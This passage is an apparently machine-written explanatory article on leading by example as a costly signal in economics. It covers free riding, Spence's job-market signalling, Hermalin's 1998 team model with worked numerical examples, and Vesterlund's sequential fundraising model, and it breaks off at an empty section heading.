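# Leading by example as a signal of what the leader knows

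## The problem before 1998: free riding and leaders who are not believed

In economics, leading by example means contributing to a shared project first and in plain view, so that others see the contribution before deciding what to contribute themselves. The person who goes first is the leader, and those who decide afterwards are the followers. Neither can command the other, which is what separates leadership from authority in Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998). Hermalin asked how a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has a motive to mislead them. He answered that her costly effort can convince them even when her words cannot. The same reasoning bears on whether an AI developer's costly safety measure could convince rival developers that it knows of a serious risk.

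### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits every member of a group, whoever paid for it. Suppose four neighbours have $10 each and can put any part of it into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund yields 50 cents to each of the four, so it is worth two dollars to the group but only 50 cents to the neighbour who gave it. Each neighbour ends up with $20 if all four give everything, and with $10 if nobody gives. If one neighbour keeps her $10 while the other three give everything, she ends up with $25 and they end up with $15 each.

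People free ride when they contribute little because they benefit from others' contributions anyway. In this example, a neighbour who cares only about her own money gives nothing, whatever she expects the others to do.

The 50 cents is the value of the project, meaning the return on each dollar contributed. If it were $1.20, each dollar would return more than it cost the giver, and all four would give everything. So what people give can depend on what they believe the value is, and someone who knows the value has information the others would like.

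### Going first when everyone knows the value

Suppose first that no neighbour knows anything the others don't. One puts in her $10 while the other three watch. Each dollar they put in would still return only 50 cents to them, so they still keep their money, and she loses $5.

The same holds in a team where people do exert some effort for their own benefit. *Endogenous leadership in teams* (Huck and Rey Biel, 2005) models two workers who share their output equally, with output proportional to effort and each further unit of effort harder than the last. Each worker's best effort depends only on his own productivity, so seeing the other's effort first doesn't change it. Leadership matters in the model only if workers dislike working more or less than their partner. If productivity and the dislike of differences are both set to 1 for each worker, each supplies 1 unit of effort when they choose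 at the same time. When one goes first, he supplies 1.4 and the other supplies 1.2. Their combined payoff would be highest if each supplied 2.

Going first can even do harm. Most projects have diminishing returns (the first streetlight on a road is worth more than the tenth), and the economist Hal Varian analysed this case in 1994. Suppose a leader's benefit from a total contribution of G is 10 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a follower's is 8 ln G. Each gives only as long as another unit brings her at least one unit of benefit, so the leader would stop at 10 on her own and the follower at 8. If they choose at the same moment, the leader gives 10 and the follower gives nothing, because the total is already above 8.

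If the leader commits first and gives nothing, the follower supplies 8 units herself, and the leader's payoff is 10 ln 8, about 20.8. Giving 10 would leave the leader with only 10 ln 10 − 10, about 13.0, so she gives nothing, and the project receives 8 units instead of the 10 it would receive if both gave simultaneously. She would contribute only if the follower would give less than about 3.7 units on her own. If the order is reversed, the keener person moves second and gives 10, which is no more than the project receives when both give simultaneously. In Varian's model, sequential contributions never produce a larger total than simultaneous ones.

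Hattori and Yamada (2019), in *Effective Leadership Selection in Complementary Teams*, trace the result to the fact that contributions are substitutes, so one person need not give what the other already has. In the exception they give, efforts reinforce each other, so that two contributions of 5 produce more than contributions of 2 and 8. A leader then gives more than she would without the chance to lead, because her effort makes the follower's more productive. This reason to lead does not depend on what the leader knows.

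People in laboratory experiments are less ruthless than the players in Varian's model. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had pairs play his game for money. In one version of the game, the total was lower when contributions came in sequence, as the theory predicts, but first movers did not secure the advantage it gives them. A version of the study from the research network CESifo, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, gives the likely reason. Some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than would have been best for themselves, and first movers gave more as a result. This complicates every later experiment on leadership, since followers may respond to a leader's contribution because they think it kind or mean, even when they learn nothing new from it.

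### Why a leader's announcement fails

If the leader knows the value of the project and the followers do not, the obvious remedy is for her to tell them.

Hermalin (2014), in *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, explains why this fails, using a team whose total output is the project's value, θ, times the sum of everyone's efforts. Each member's payoff is the whole output minus e²/2, where e is her own effort. A follower who expects the value to be θ̂ chooses e to maximise θ̂e − e²/2, so she sets her effort equal to the value she expects, e = θ̂.

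Suppose the value is either 1 or 3, with equal odds, and there are four followers. Each supplies 3 units of effort if they believe the value is 3, and 1 unit if they believe it is 1. A leader who knows the value is 1 collects 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 from their work if she convinces them it is 3, but only 4 if she tells the truth. A leader who knows the value is 3 collects 36 if they believe her and 12 if they think it is 1. Both would therefore announce 3. The followers can work this out, so they ignore the announcement and keep their original estimate of 2, the average of the two possible values.

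The loss falls on the honest leader of a good project, who collects 24 instead of the 36 she would get if her followers knew the project was good. She can't convince them by telling them, because a leader with a poor project could say the same thing. Both have a reason to say it, since a leader wants more effort from her followers whatever the project is worth. If a leader with a poor project wanted her followers to make no effort, followers would have some reason to believe what a leader told them.

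A leader's lie can make followers better off by reducing their free riding. Suppose the true value is 1 and four followers are fooled into supplying 3 units of effort each. Each gets 12 from the group's output, less 4.5 for her own effort, which leaves 7.5. Had they known the truth, each would have had 3.5. But any one of them who saw through the lie could cut her effort to 1 and have 9.5, so each has a reason to be sceptical even when believing the lie would benefit them all.

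Whether followers believe a leader depends largely on the kind of information she holds. She can misreport soft information, such as her own judgement of a project's prospects. She can withhold hard information, such as a signed contract, but others can verify it once she shows it. If followers know she has hard information, they can infer the project's value even when she stays silent. Suppose the value is 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, and followers know she has proof of it. A leader with proof of 3 shows it. Silence then suggests 1 or 2, an average of 1.5, so a leader with proof of 2 shows hers too. Only a leader with proof of 1 then has any reason to stay silent, so followers can conclude from silence that the value is 1. This reasoning fails if she might have no proof to show. Most of what follows concerns soft information, where she needs some other way to be believed.

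### Spence's answer: an act that only some would choose

The economist Michael Spence had found such a way in a different setting. A signal, in his sense, is an observable act that lets others infer the actor's private information, because her willingness to perform it depends on that information. Economists call each version of the actor, defined by what she privately knows, a type. The leader above has two types, one who knows the value is 1 and one who knows it is 3.

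In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones. Poor workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. Education doesn't change what either produces, but y units of it cost a poor worker y and a good worker only y/2, counting both money and strain. Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least y* units are good and the rest are poor, and pays them accordingly. Each worker then chooses either no education and a wage of 1, or exactly y* units and a wage of 2.

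| Education required (y*) | Poor worker's net pay if educated | Good worker's net pay if educated | Net pay if uneducated | Who gets educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | good workers only |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | neither |

The employer turns out to be right only in the middle row. Poor workers don't meet the requirement if 2 − y* is less than 1, and good workers do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must lie between 1 and 2. More generally, the act must be worthwhile for the type with good news but not for the type with bad news. An onlooker learns nothing from an act that both types would choose, or that neither would, even if it is costly.

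The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the Nobel prize Spence shared that year, states that signaling can succeed only if its cost differs sufficiently among senders. Spence pointed out that such a difference does not guarantee success. For example, if education came only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, one unit would be too little to deter less productive workers, and three would be too much for more productive ones.

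A signal can work and still leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are good and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once education separates them, poor workers get 1 and good workers have less than 1.5 left after paying for it. Both groups lose because the education costs money and adds nothing to output. A leader's contribution to a public good is different because followers benefit from it whether or not they learn anything from it.

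### What followers can learn from an act

An equilibrium is separating if the act fully reveals the leader's type, semi-separating if it partly reveals it, and pooling if it reveals nothing. All three can arise with the leader of four followers. Suppose that she can publicly spend a sum on something useless to everybody, and that the followers would conclude the value is 1 if she didn't. If they believe the value is 3 rather than 1, she gains 8 when the true value is 1 and 24 when it is 3. The act costs both types the same, but the followers' effort is worth more to the leader when the value is 3.

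- If the sum is between 8 and 24, only the leader with the good project spends it, and the followers learn the value exactly.
- If it is below 4, both types spend it. The followers have learned nothing and still expect 2.
- If it is between 4 and 8, the leader with the good project always spends it and the other does so some of the time.

At a price of 6, for example, the leader with the poor project spends the money one time in three. Followers who see the money spent raise their estimate of the chance of a good project from one in two to three in four, and supply 2.5 units each. This brings her 6 more than admitting the truth would, which equals what she spent, so she does equally well whether she bluffs or not.

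The concept behind these cases is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires that each person's strategy be the best available given her beliefs, and that people revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule from the acts they observe. Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, gives the rule for signaling. The probability of a type after an act is the prior probability of that type times the chance that it would act that way, divided by the sum of the same product over all types. If no type was supposed to take the act, that sum is zero, so the rule does not apply and followers may hold any belief.

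That freedom allows many equilibria. In one equilibrium of Spence's market, every worker gets 0.4 units of education because the employer would assume that anyone without it was unproductive. The employer requires the diploma even though it carries no information. In another, nobody studies because education would not improve the employer's opinion of them enough to be worthwhile. Similarly, the leader has no reason to spend if followers would not respond to her spending.

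Theorists have tried to rule out the less reasonable beliefs. In a test that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987, onlookers ask who could have gained from an unexpected act. Suppose neither type was expected to spend anything, and a leader spends 10. With a poor project, she would have been better off keeping the money even if the act convinced everyone that the value was 3. With a good project, she would come out ahead if it convinced them. So the followers should conclude that the project is good. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, many such refinements select the cheapest signal that still separates the types. These refinements are demanding, because followers have to work out the leader's gains and losses under beliefs that nobody yet holds.

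### Evidence about the project or about the contributor

Spence also cautioned that a characteristic may be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not to another. This problem matters more for leaders than for job applicants. A leader may contribute because she knows that the project is good, but she may also contribute because she is rich or generous, or wants to appear so.

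Generous leaders weaken the signal. Suppose the sum is 10, so that among leaders who care only about their own returns, only those with a good project spend it. Now suppose half of all leaders are generous and spend it whatever the project's value. When followers see the money spent, the chance of a good project is two in three, and they supply about 2.3 units each instead of 3. If every leader were generous, followers would learn nothing about the project from the spending and would supply 2 again. For each model and experiment from 1998 onwards, the question is therefore when a costly contribution is evidence about the project and not only about the person who makes it.

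## 1998: Hermalin's model of a leader whose effort is believed

In Hermalin's model, circulated in 1996 and published in 1998, the leader signals the project's value by working on it herself. Followers who see her work harder than she would on a poor project can conclude that the project is good. Unlike education in Spence's model, her effort adds to output, so a team can do better when only the leader knows the project's value than when everyone does.

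### The team and its contracts

The team has several identical members. Its output V is the value of the project, θ, times the sum of everyone's efforts, as in the earlier example of a leader with four followers, but here the members divide the output among themselves. Extra effort is again more burdensome the harder a member already works. Only the leader learns θ, after the members have agreed on their shares and before anyone starts work. She chooses her effort first, and the others see it before choosing theirs.

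According to Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) in *Leadership and Economic Theory*, the members' contract can make pay depend on output and on anything the leader announces about θ, but not on θ itself or on how hard anyone works.

These limits leave free riding in place, since a member with a third of the output receives only a third of what her extra hour produces. She would work as hard as is best for the team only if the contract gave her everything that hour produces, and it can't do that for all three members because they share one output. Bengt Holmström had shown in 1982 that no division of the output solves this problem if the team must share out exactly what it makes and cannot pay for effort directly.

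When all the members have the same information, they can do no better than equal shares. Suppose three members work on a project worth 6 per unit of effort. With shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, they work 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units. With equal shares, they work 2 units each. Total effort is 6 units in both cases, but the members' combined disutility from effort is 6.75 with unequal shares and 6 with equal shares, because each extra unit of work is harder on a person than the last.

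### A three-member example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not Hermalin's own. Three members share the output equally, and effort costs e²/2. The value θ is 6 in the good state and 3 in the bad state, with equal odds. Each member's payoff is therefore

(θ/3) × (total effort) − e²/2.

Each unit of effort, whoever supplies it, gives every member a benefit of 2 in the good state and 1 in the bad state. A member who influences nobody else works until the burden of another unit equals its benefit to her, so her effort is a third of the value she expects.

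If everyone knows θ, each member puts in 2 units of effort in the good state and ends up with 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. In the bad state, each puts in 1 unit and ends up with 1 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The team would do best if each member put in 6 units in the good state and 3 in the bad. Each would then end up with 18 and 4.5, respectively.

If only the leader knows θ, an announcement fails for the same reason as before. In the bad state, she gets 2.5 if she tells the truth. If she says that the value is 6 and the two followers believe her, they work 2 each, she works 1, and she gets 1 × 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

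The followers can watch her work instead. Working 2 units, as she would if everyone knew the state was good, is not enough to convince them. If a leader in the bad state worked 2 and the followers believed the state was good, she would get 1 × 6 − 2 = 4, well above 2.5. The next table gives her payoff at several levels of effort, assuming the followers each respond by working 2.

| Leader's effort | Her payoff if the state is bad | Her payoff if the state is good |
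|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 3.375 | 9.875 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

If the leader in the bad state works 3 units, she gets exactly what she would get by revealing the state honestly, so she gains nothing by imitating the leader in the good state. Working any more than 3 would leave her worse off than honesty. The leader in the good state still gets 9.5 when she works 3. If she let the followers think the state was bad, they would work 1 each, and the best she could do would be to work 2 herself and get 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. So she works 3, and the followers believe that the state is good.

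Convincing the followers makes each of them work one unit more, which is worth 2 to the leader in the bad state and 4 in the good state. To convince them, she has to work 3 units. Apart from this gain, doing so lowers her payoff by 2 in the bad state, where she would otherwise work 1 unit and gets little return from the extra effort. In the good state it lowers her payoff by only 0.5, because she would have worked 2 units anyway and receives part of what the third produces.

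How much harder she must work depends on how far apart the states are. If the good state were worth 15 or more and the bad state still 3, the leader in the good state could work as she would with everyone informed. A leader in the bad state would not want to match her 5 units of effort, even if doing so convinced others that the state was good. Wallis and colleagues describe Hermalin's two-state result as requiring the leader to exceed her ordinary effort. In this example, that is right as long as the good state is worth less than five times as much as the bad one.

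### Why the team gains from her extra work

The members' combined payoffs depend on who knows what:

| Arrangement | Bad state | Good state | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows θ | 10.125 | 23.625 | 16.875 |
| The leader knows θ but works unseen | 9.25 | 25.75 | 17.5 |
| Everyone knows θ | 7.5 | 30 | 18.75 |
| The leader knows θ and works first, in view | 7.5 | 33.5 | 20.5 |
| Best possible efforts | 13.5 | 54 | 33.75 |

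When nobody knows θ, all three expect 4.5 and work 1.5. If only the leader knows θ and the followers can't see her effort, she can still match it to the state, which adds 0.625 to the expected total. Telling the followers θ as well adds another 1.25. They then work less in the bad state, which hurts the team because they were already working too little, but they work more in the good state, where their effort is worth twice as much.

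The total rises again when the followers have to infer θ from what the leader does, even though they learn just as much and work just as hard as if someone had told them. Only the leader's effort changes, from 2 units to 3 in the good state. She would not supply the third unit if she had nobody to convince, because the extra effort lowers her payoff by 2.5 and brings her only 2 in return. But it also brings each follower 2, so the team as a whole receives 6, a net gain of 3.5 in the good state and 1.75 on average.

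Free riding would keep the leader's effort at 2, although 6 would be best for the team. Because the followers won't take her word for what she knows, she raises her effort to 3 to convince them, which makes the team better off. Her motive is selfish throughout, since she gets a third of whatever the followers produce and so wants them to work harder.

So a team with good data about its project might do better to keep them secret, as long as someone with access to the data goes first and the others can see what she does. If the members can't see each other's work, secrecy lowers the expected total from 18.75 to 17.5.

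### Leader sacrifice

Hermalin also considered a leader who convinces her followers by giving something up, which he called leader sacrifice. His examples, which Wallis and colleagues quote, are a leader who promises a big party or extra holidays at the end of a project, and one who buys pizza and coffee for people working late. The followers reason that she would not be so generous unless their effort were going to pay off.

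In the three-member example, a leader in the bad state would gain 2 by persuading the followers that the state is good, so a gift totaling 2 is just enough to deter her from pretending. In the good state, the leader gives each follower 1, and all three members then work 2 units each. She ends with 8 and each follower with 11.

The total in the good state is 30, the same as when everyone knows θ, because a gift only moves money from one member to others. The expected total over both states is 18.75, compared with 20.5 for leading by example. If the leader spent the 2 on something that nobody wanted, the total in the good state would be 28.

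The leader, too, prefers work to a gift, because leading by example leaves her with 9.5 in the good state, compared with 8 from a gift. A gift reduces her payoff by the same amount in either state, while extra effort reduces it much less when the project is good. Sacrifice is therefore mainly useful when followers can't see the leader's work or when her work would contribute little. She also has to be unable to take the sacrifice back, since a promised party that she could cancel would be just another announcement.

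### Who pays for it

Leading by example benefits the followers more than the leader. In the good state, the leader gets 9.5 and each follower gets 12, whereas each of them would get 10 if everyone knew θ. Averaged over both states, the leader gets 6 and each follower gets 7.25, compared with 6.25 for each of the three if everyone knew θ.

She would therefore rather have proof. If she had a signed contract to show in the good state, she could work her usual 2 units and end up with 10. Each follower would lose 2, so the followers are better off with a leader who has only her judgement to go on. This means that followers do not always want more openness from their leaders.

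In the bad state she would also rather work unseen. The followers would then go on expecting 4.5, and she would get 3.5 instead of the 2.5 she gets from visible work. But hiding her work doesn't help her if she can choose whether to be seen after she has learned θ. In the good state she prefers to be seen, because she gets 9.5 rather than 8, so followers who can't see her work conclude that the state is bad. Hermalin later described this as a general feature of such models, in which concealment makes followers so pessimistic that the leader does better to reveal what she knows.

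The leader's payoff of 6 is lower than her followers', but higher than the 5.625 each member would expect if nobody knew θ.

### When the value can be anything

If a project has only two possible values, a leader who knows the value is high only has to distinguish herself from one who knows it is low. Most projects have a range of possible values, so the leader must also convince her followers that the value is not slightly lower than it is.

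This version is simplest as a public good in which each person enjoys the whole of V, as in the team of four followers in the previous section. There are N followers and one leader, effort costs e²/2, and θ can take any value from zero upwards. A follower who infers the value θ̂ from the leader's effort works θ̂. If the leader works e, her payoff is

θ × [e + N θ̂(e)] − e²/2.

One more unit of her own effort brings her θ directly. It also raises the followers' estimate, by an amount written θ̂′(e), and each of the N followers then works that much more, which brings her another N θ θ̂′(e). She stops when the two gains together equal the cost of the next unit, which is e:

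θ × [1 + N θ̂′(e)] = e.

In a separating equilibrium the followers' inference must also be right. Try the rule that she works in proportion to the value, e = ξθ for some number ξ. Followers who see e then infer that the value is e/ξ, so each extra unit of her effort raises their estimate by 1/ξ. Putting this into the condition gives θ(1 + N/ξ) = ξθ. Cancelling θ and multiplying by ξ leaves

ξ² − ξ − N = 0, so ξ = (1 + √(1 + 4N))/2.

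The other root is negative, and effort can't be negative. With two followers, ξ is 2, so the leader works twice as hard as each of them. If everyone knew θ, all three would work equally hard.

The lowest possible value of the project determines where the leader's effort rule starts. A leader who knows that the project has this value works as hard as she would if the followers knew it too, since they can't think any worse of the project. When the lowest value is zero, she does nothing at that value, and the rule e = ξθ fits. When it is 1 and there are two followers, her effort is 1 at that value, and above it her effort satisfies (2θ − e)(θ + e)² = 4. Her effort is then about 2.78 when θ is 1.5 and 5.95 when θ is 3. The simple rule gives 3 and 6, so it soon becomes a good approximation as θ rises.

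The leader is under more pressure in a bigger team because she can influence more people's effort. In this table, efforts are multiples of θ and payoffs are multiples of θ², and each follower's effort is 1 in every row.

| Followers | Leader's effort | Leader's effort that would be best for the group | Leader's payoff: everyone informed / leading by example | Each follower's payoff: everyone informed / leading by example |
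|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 2 | 1.5 / 1.31 | 1.5 / 2.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 / 2 | 2.5 / 3.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 / 4.5 | 6.5 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 13 | 12.5 / 8 | 12.5 / 15.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 21 | 20.5 / 12.5 | 20.5 / 24.5 |

The leader never works more than would be best for the whole group, however large it is. But convincing the followers takes much more from her than in the two-state example, 8 out of 20.5 with 20 followers compared with 0.5 out of 10. She has to outdo a leader whose project is slightly worse, who in turn has to outdo one whose project is slightly worse again, and so on down to zero. She therefore has a strong reason to look for proof of how good her project is.

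Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, gives the same result for three workers who share output equally, and credits it to Hermalin's original paper. The leader's effort is 2θ/3 and each follower's is θ/3. Total welfare is θ², compared with 5θ²/6 if everyone knows θ and a maximum of 3θ²/2. This is the two-follower case in different units, because each worker gets a third of the output.

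Zhou also derives the leader's condition for any shares and any convex cost of effort, and finds that the leader always works at least as hard as she would if everyone were informed. His formula implies that cutting her share from a third to a little over a fifth, and giving the difference to the followers, raises total welfare to about 1.02θ² but leaves her worse off. Her desire to impress the followers already makes her work, so a share of the output does more good when it goes to them, since they have nobody to impress.

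Zhou then asks whether both followers should see the leader's work. Suppose only the first follower sees it, and the second sees only what the first does. The first follower now has someone to convince, so his effort rises from a third of θ to 0.54θ. The leader has more to gain from convincing him, so her effort rises to 0.73θ. Total welfare reaches about 1.14θ². The second follower must not see the leader's work, because he would then learn θ from her and the first follower would have no reason to work so hard.

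### Other equilibria

In the three-member example, the leader works 3 units in the good state because the followers take 3 as proof that the state is good and anything less as a sign that it is bad. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also allows the followers to require more. If they required 4 units, the leader in the good state would comply, since her payoff would be 8, compared with 6 if they thought the state was bad. She would comply with any requirement up to about 4.83 units.

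Followers benefit from being hard to convince. When they insist on an effort of 4 from the leader, each gets 14 instead of 12 in the good state, and the team's total rises from 33.5 to 36.

There are also equilibria in which the followers learn nothing from the leader's effort, even though she goes first. In one, she works 2 units whatever the state, and the followers would treat any other effort as a sign that the state is bad. When they see 2 units, they keep their estimate of 4.5 for θ and work 1.5 each. The leader gets 3 in the bad state and 8 in the good. She has no reason to change, because any other effort would bring her at most 2.5 in the bad state and 6 in the good. The expected total is 18.25, less than if everyone knew θ.

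Followers can also learn only part of what the leader knows. In one equilibrium, the leader works 2.5 units in the good state and copies that effort seven times in nine in the bad state. Followers who see 2.5 units then put the chance of the good state at nine in sixteen and work about 1.56 units each. In the bad state, copying therefore gives the leader a payoff of 2.5, the same as honesty.

The test that Cho and Kreps proposed removes all of these equilibria except the one in which she works 3. In the equilibrium where she always works 2, she gets 3 in the bad state and 8 in the good state. If she unexpectedly worked 3, she would get at most 2.5 in the bad state, even if the followers were fully convinced that the state was good, but she could get 9.5 in the good state. The followers should therefore conclude that the state is good, which gives her a reason to work 3 when it is. The same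 argument applies to followers who insist on 4 units. Working 3.1 would leave her worse off in the bad state whatever they thought, so they have no good reason to doubt her if she does it.

The equilibrium that survives requires the least sacrifice from the leader of any separating equilibrium. It is also the worst separating equilibrium for the team, because here, unlike in Spence's market, a signal that requires more sacrifice does more good.

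The difficulty partly disappears when the value is continuous and has no upper limit. Under the rule e = ξθ, every level of effort is one that some leader would choose, so followers never have to interpret an effort that no leader would choose in equilibrium. Zhou finds that there is only one separating equilibrium when each follower watches one person.

Beliefs about unexpected acts matter again when a follower watches two leaders who both know θ. If their efforts point to different values, one of them must have departed from the equilibrium, but the follower can't use Bayes' rule to work out which. Zhou assumes that the follower believes the lower value. Neither leader then gains by working harder than the other, so both may work only as hard as they would if everyone knew θ. But each also loses by working less than the other, so both can work harder in equilibrium, up to 0.54θ. Total welfare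 can range from 5θ²/6 to about 1.07θ², depending on what the leaders expect of each other. If the follower believed the higher value, no separating equilibrium would exist, because a leader could slack and rely on the other's effort to convince the follower, or work too hard and make the follower overestimate θ.

### What the result depends on

Hermalin's argument needs several assumptions, and some do more work than others.

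- **Efforts simply add up.** Nothing one member does changes what another's effort yields. If everyone knows θ, it makes no difference who goes first, so any effect of leading comes from information. In Varian's model, by contrast, a contribution reduces what others want to give. Later models of charitable giving have to deal with that crowding out.
- **The leader knows θ exactly, and the followers know that she does.** They have no information of their own to set against hers.
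- **The followers see exactly how hard she works.** They might see only whether she takes part. Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, find that a leader who reveals only part of what she knows can sometimes do better still.
- **The team works together once.** She has no reputation to build or lose, a restriction that Hermalin (2007), in *Leading for the long term*, lifts.
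- **Nobody can pay for effort directly.** Otherwise the contract could deal with free riding, and the leader's extra work would have much less to offset.

Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2014), in *How to share it out*, show how much the model's results depend on the ban on paying for effort. Their contract still can't use efforts directly, but it can use a ranking of who worked hardest, which may contain errors. The leader announces θ, everyone works, and the members divide the output unevenly according to the ranking, the announcement and the output itself. Competition for the larger shares counters free riding.

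The shares also remove the leader's reason to lie. Under this contract, once she has announced a value, her best choice is to work as hard as that value would require. Exaggeration no longer brings her an easy gain, so the followers can believe her, and everyone works as hard as is best for the team. A leader's words may be enough in a partnership that can rank its members in this way, but few groups of strangers, and no group of competitors, have such a contract.

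Wallis and colleagues object that Hermalin leaves out inspiration. Hermalin cites Martin Luther King at the head of civil rights marches as a case of leading by example, and they answer that King's speeches surely moved people too. They propose that a leader's words can strengthen followers' hopes, and that people may find striving for a cause rewarding in itself. This is a fair criticism of the model's scope, but it doesn't refute his argument about information, because a speech can make people care more about a project without giving them any better reason to believe what the speaker says about its chances.

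The model assumes that followers know what effort costs the leader and what she wants from it, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Her three units of effort convince them only because they can work out that a leader in the bad state would gain nothing by working that much. If e units cost her e²/4 instead of e²/2, she would get 4.75 in the bad state by working 3 units and being believed, but only 3 by being honest. Followers who can't tell whether their leader has this lower cost can't take her three units as proof that the project is good.

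## 2003 to 2007: charitable giving, crowding out and repeated leadership

Hermalin's 1998 model omits crowding out, an effect Varian had found in which one person's contribution gives others a reason to contribute less. Crowding out is common in charitable giving, where a large early gift may lead later donors to keep their money. A leader who gives a lot to show that a charity is good also gives others less reason to donate.

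Vesterlund (2002, in print 2003), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, asked which effect is stronger. Varian's model implies that fundraisers should keep early gifts quiet, and she wanted to explain why they instead open campaigns by announcing a large "leadership" gift and often urge donors who would rather stay anonymous to give publicly. The chairman of the trustees of Johns Hopkins University explained the practice by saying that "fundamentally we are all followers".

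Announcing gifts while a campaign is still running suggests that fundraisers expect those gifts to affect what other people give. Vesterlund points out that if the only purpose were to give donors recognition they enjoy, a charity could publish their names after the campaign.

### Crowding out when everyone knows the quality

Vesterlund's model has two donors with equal incomes. Each divides her money between herself and the charity, and her payoff is

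√(money she keeps) + v × √(total given to the charity),

where v is the charity's quality, 1 if it is good and 0 if it is worthless. Quality here plays the part that the value of the project played in Hermalin's model. The dollar amounts below apply her formulas to donors with $630 each, a sum chosen because most of the results come out as whole numbers.

If both donors know that the charity is good, each gives until the money she has left equals the charity's total. Each therefore gives $210, and the charity receives $420. After seeing the leader give g dollars, the follower gives (630 − g)/2 dollars, so each extra dollar from the leader reduces the follower's gift by 50 cents.

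A leader who could commit to giving only once would take advantage of this by giving nothing. The follower would then give $315, and, as in Varian's result, the charity would receive less than if both had given at the same time, in this case $105 less.

Vesterlund doubted that a leader could make such a commitment, because no fundraiser would turn down a second gift from her. If the leader can add to her gift later, she ends up giving $210 after all, and the total is $420 whether or not the fundraiser announces the first gift. Fundraisers would then have no reason to announce it unless donors learned something from it.

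Vesterlund's choice of assumption affects the result. She notes that if crowding out is added to Hermalin's model and the leader can commit to a single contribution, the charity often does better not to announce the gift.

### Paying to find out whether a charity is good

Now suppose the charity is equally likely to be good or worthless. The fundraiser knows which, but donors have no reason to take his word for it. The leader can pay for an investigation that reveals the truth. Events then run as follows:

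1. The fundraiser decides whether to announce the leader's gift.
2. The leader decides whether to investigate. Nobody else sees whether she did or what she found.
3. The leader gives, and the follower sees the amount if the fundraiser announces it.
4. The follower gives, and the leader can add to her gift at the same time.

A leader who finds that the charity is worthless gives nothing. She has no motive to deceive the follower, because she gains nothing when the charity raises more. The follower has to worry that a leader who never investigated will give generously to look as if she had, because this leader still thinks the charity may be good and would like the follower to give more.

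If the leader admits that she hasn't investigated, both donors give $70 and her payoff is √560 + ½√140, or about 29.6. Suppose she instead gives $210, the amount she would give if everyone knew the charity was good, and the follower takes this as proof that it is. The follower then gives $210 too, and the leader's payoff rises to √420 + ½√420, or about 30.7. Because she gains by bluffing, a gift of $210 doesn't prove that the charity is good.

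At a gift of $270, bluffing no longer benefits the leader. The follower would respond with $180, and the bluffing leader's payoff would be √360 + ½√450, which is again about 29.6. A leader who has investigated and knows the charity is good still gives $270, because each dollar the charity receives is worth twice as much to her as to someone who thinks the odds are even. The follower therefore believes the charity is good when he sees a gift of $270.

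The following table shows what a good charity receives in each case. In the second row, the investigation costs $20.

| What the donors know | Leader gives | Follower gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has investigated | $70 | $70 | $140 |
| Leader has investigated, gift kept quiet | $305 | $0 | $305 |
| Both know the charity is good | $210 | $210 | $420 |
| Leader has investigated, gift announced | $270 | $180 | $450 |

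Crowding out still reduces the follower's gift in the last row. If she had still thought the odds were even, a gift of $270 would have led her to give nothing, but once convinced, she gives $180. Her gift is larger than the $70 she would have given in ignorance as long as the leader gives less than $490, so in this example the good news easily outweighs the crowding out.

The charity also raises more than the $420 it would get if everyone knew its quality, because the leader gives $60 more than she would then and the follower gives only $30 less. As in Hermalin's team, the leader's need to convince others offsets part of the free riding. The total rises only because crowding out is incomplete. In Varian's version, a follower cuts her gift by a dollar for each dollar the leader adds, so the leader's extra giving would save the follower money without raising the total. The total would rise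 only if the leader alone gave more than the follower wanted the charity to raise altogether.

### When the fundraiser announces

The leader investigates only if the price is low enough. With even odds, she will pay up to about $122, or 19% of her income, if the fundraiser will announce her gift, but only about $30 if he won't. Her knowledge is worth more to her when she can pass it on, because the follower then contributes as well. When the gift is secret, the follower leaves the giving to the leader, who knows whether it is worthwhile.

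If the investigation costs more than $122, nobody pays for it, and every charity receives $140 whether or not it announces gifts. If it costs less, there is an equilibrium in which good charities always announce the first gift and raise more than $420. Worthless charities announce it at least some of the time, and receive nothing whether or not they do.

Announcing a gift can't prove that a charity is good. If only good charities announced gifts, later donors would trust any charity that did, and worthless charities would start announcing gifts too. Later donors therefore have to learn about the charity from the size of the gift.

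Below about $30 there is a second kind of equilibrium, in which good charities never announce a gift because donors would assume that a charity announcing one is worthless. The leader still investigates, and a good charity raises at most $315. Vesterlund considers this equilibrium less plausible because a good charity would do much better in the other one, but her model doesn't rule it out.

She also let the follower investigate, and found that the follower still leaves it to the leader. After an announced gift, a follower would only pay for an investigation if she thought the leader hadn't investigated. But a leader who expected the follower to investigate would do so herself and, if the news was good, hide it by giving little, so that the follower would discover it and give more. The follower can work this out, so she concludes that the leader is informed and that she needn't pay to investigate.

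The model depends heavily on two further assumptions. The fundraiser must report the gift truthfully, which Vesterlund thinks reasonable because others can verify the amount. The follower must also know who gave it. Suppose the leader secretly had $1,260 instead of $630. She would give $252 even if she had not investigated the charity and had no hope of persuading anybody, so a gift of $270 from her would be hardly any evidence that the charity was good.

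### The informed donor's motive to exaggerate

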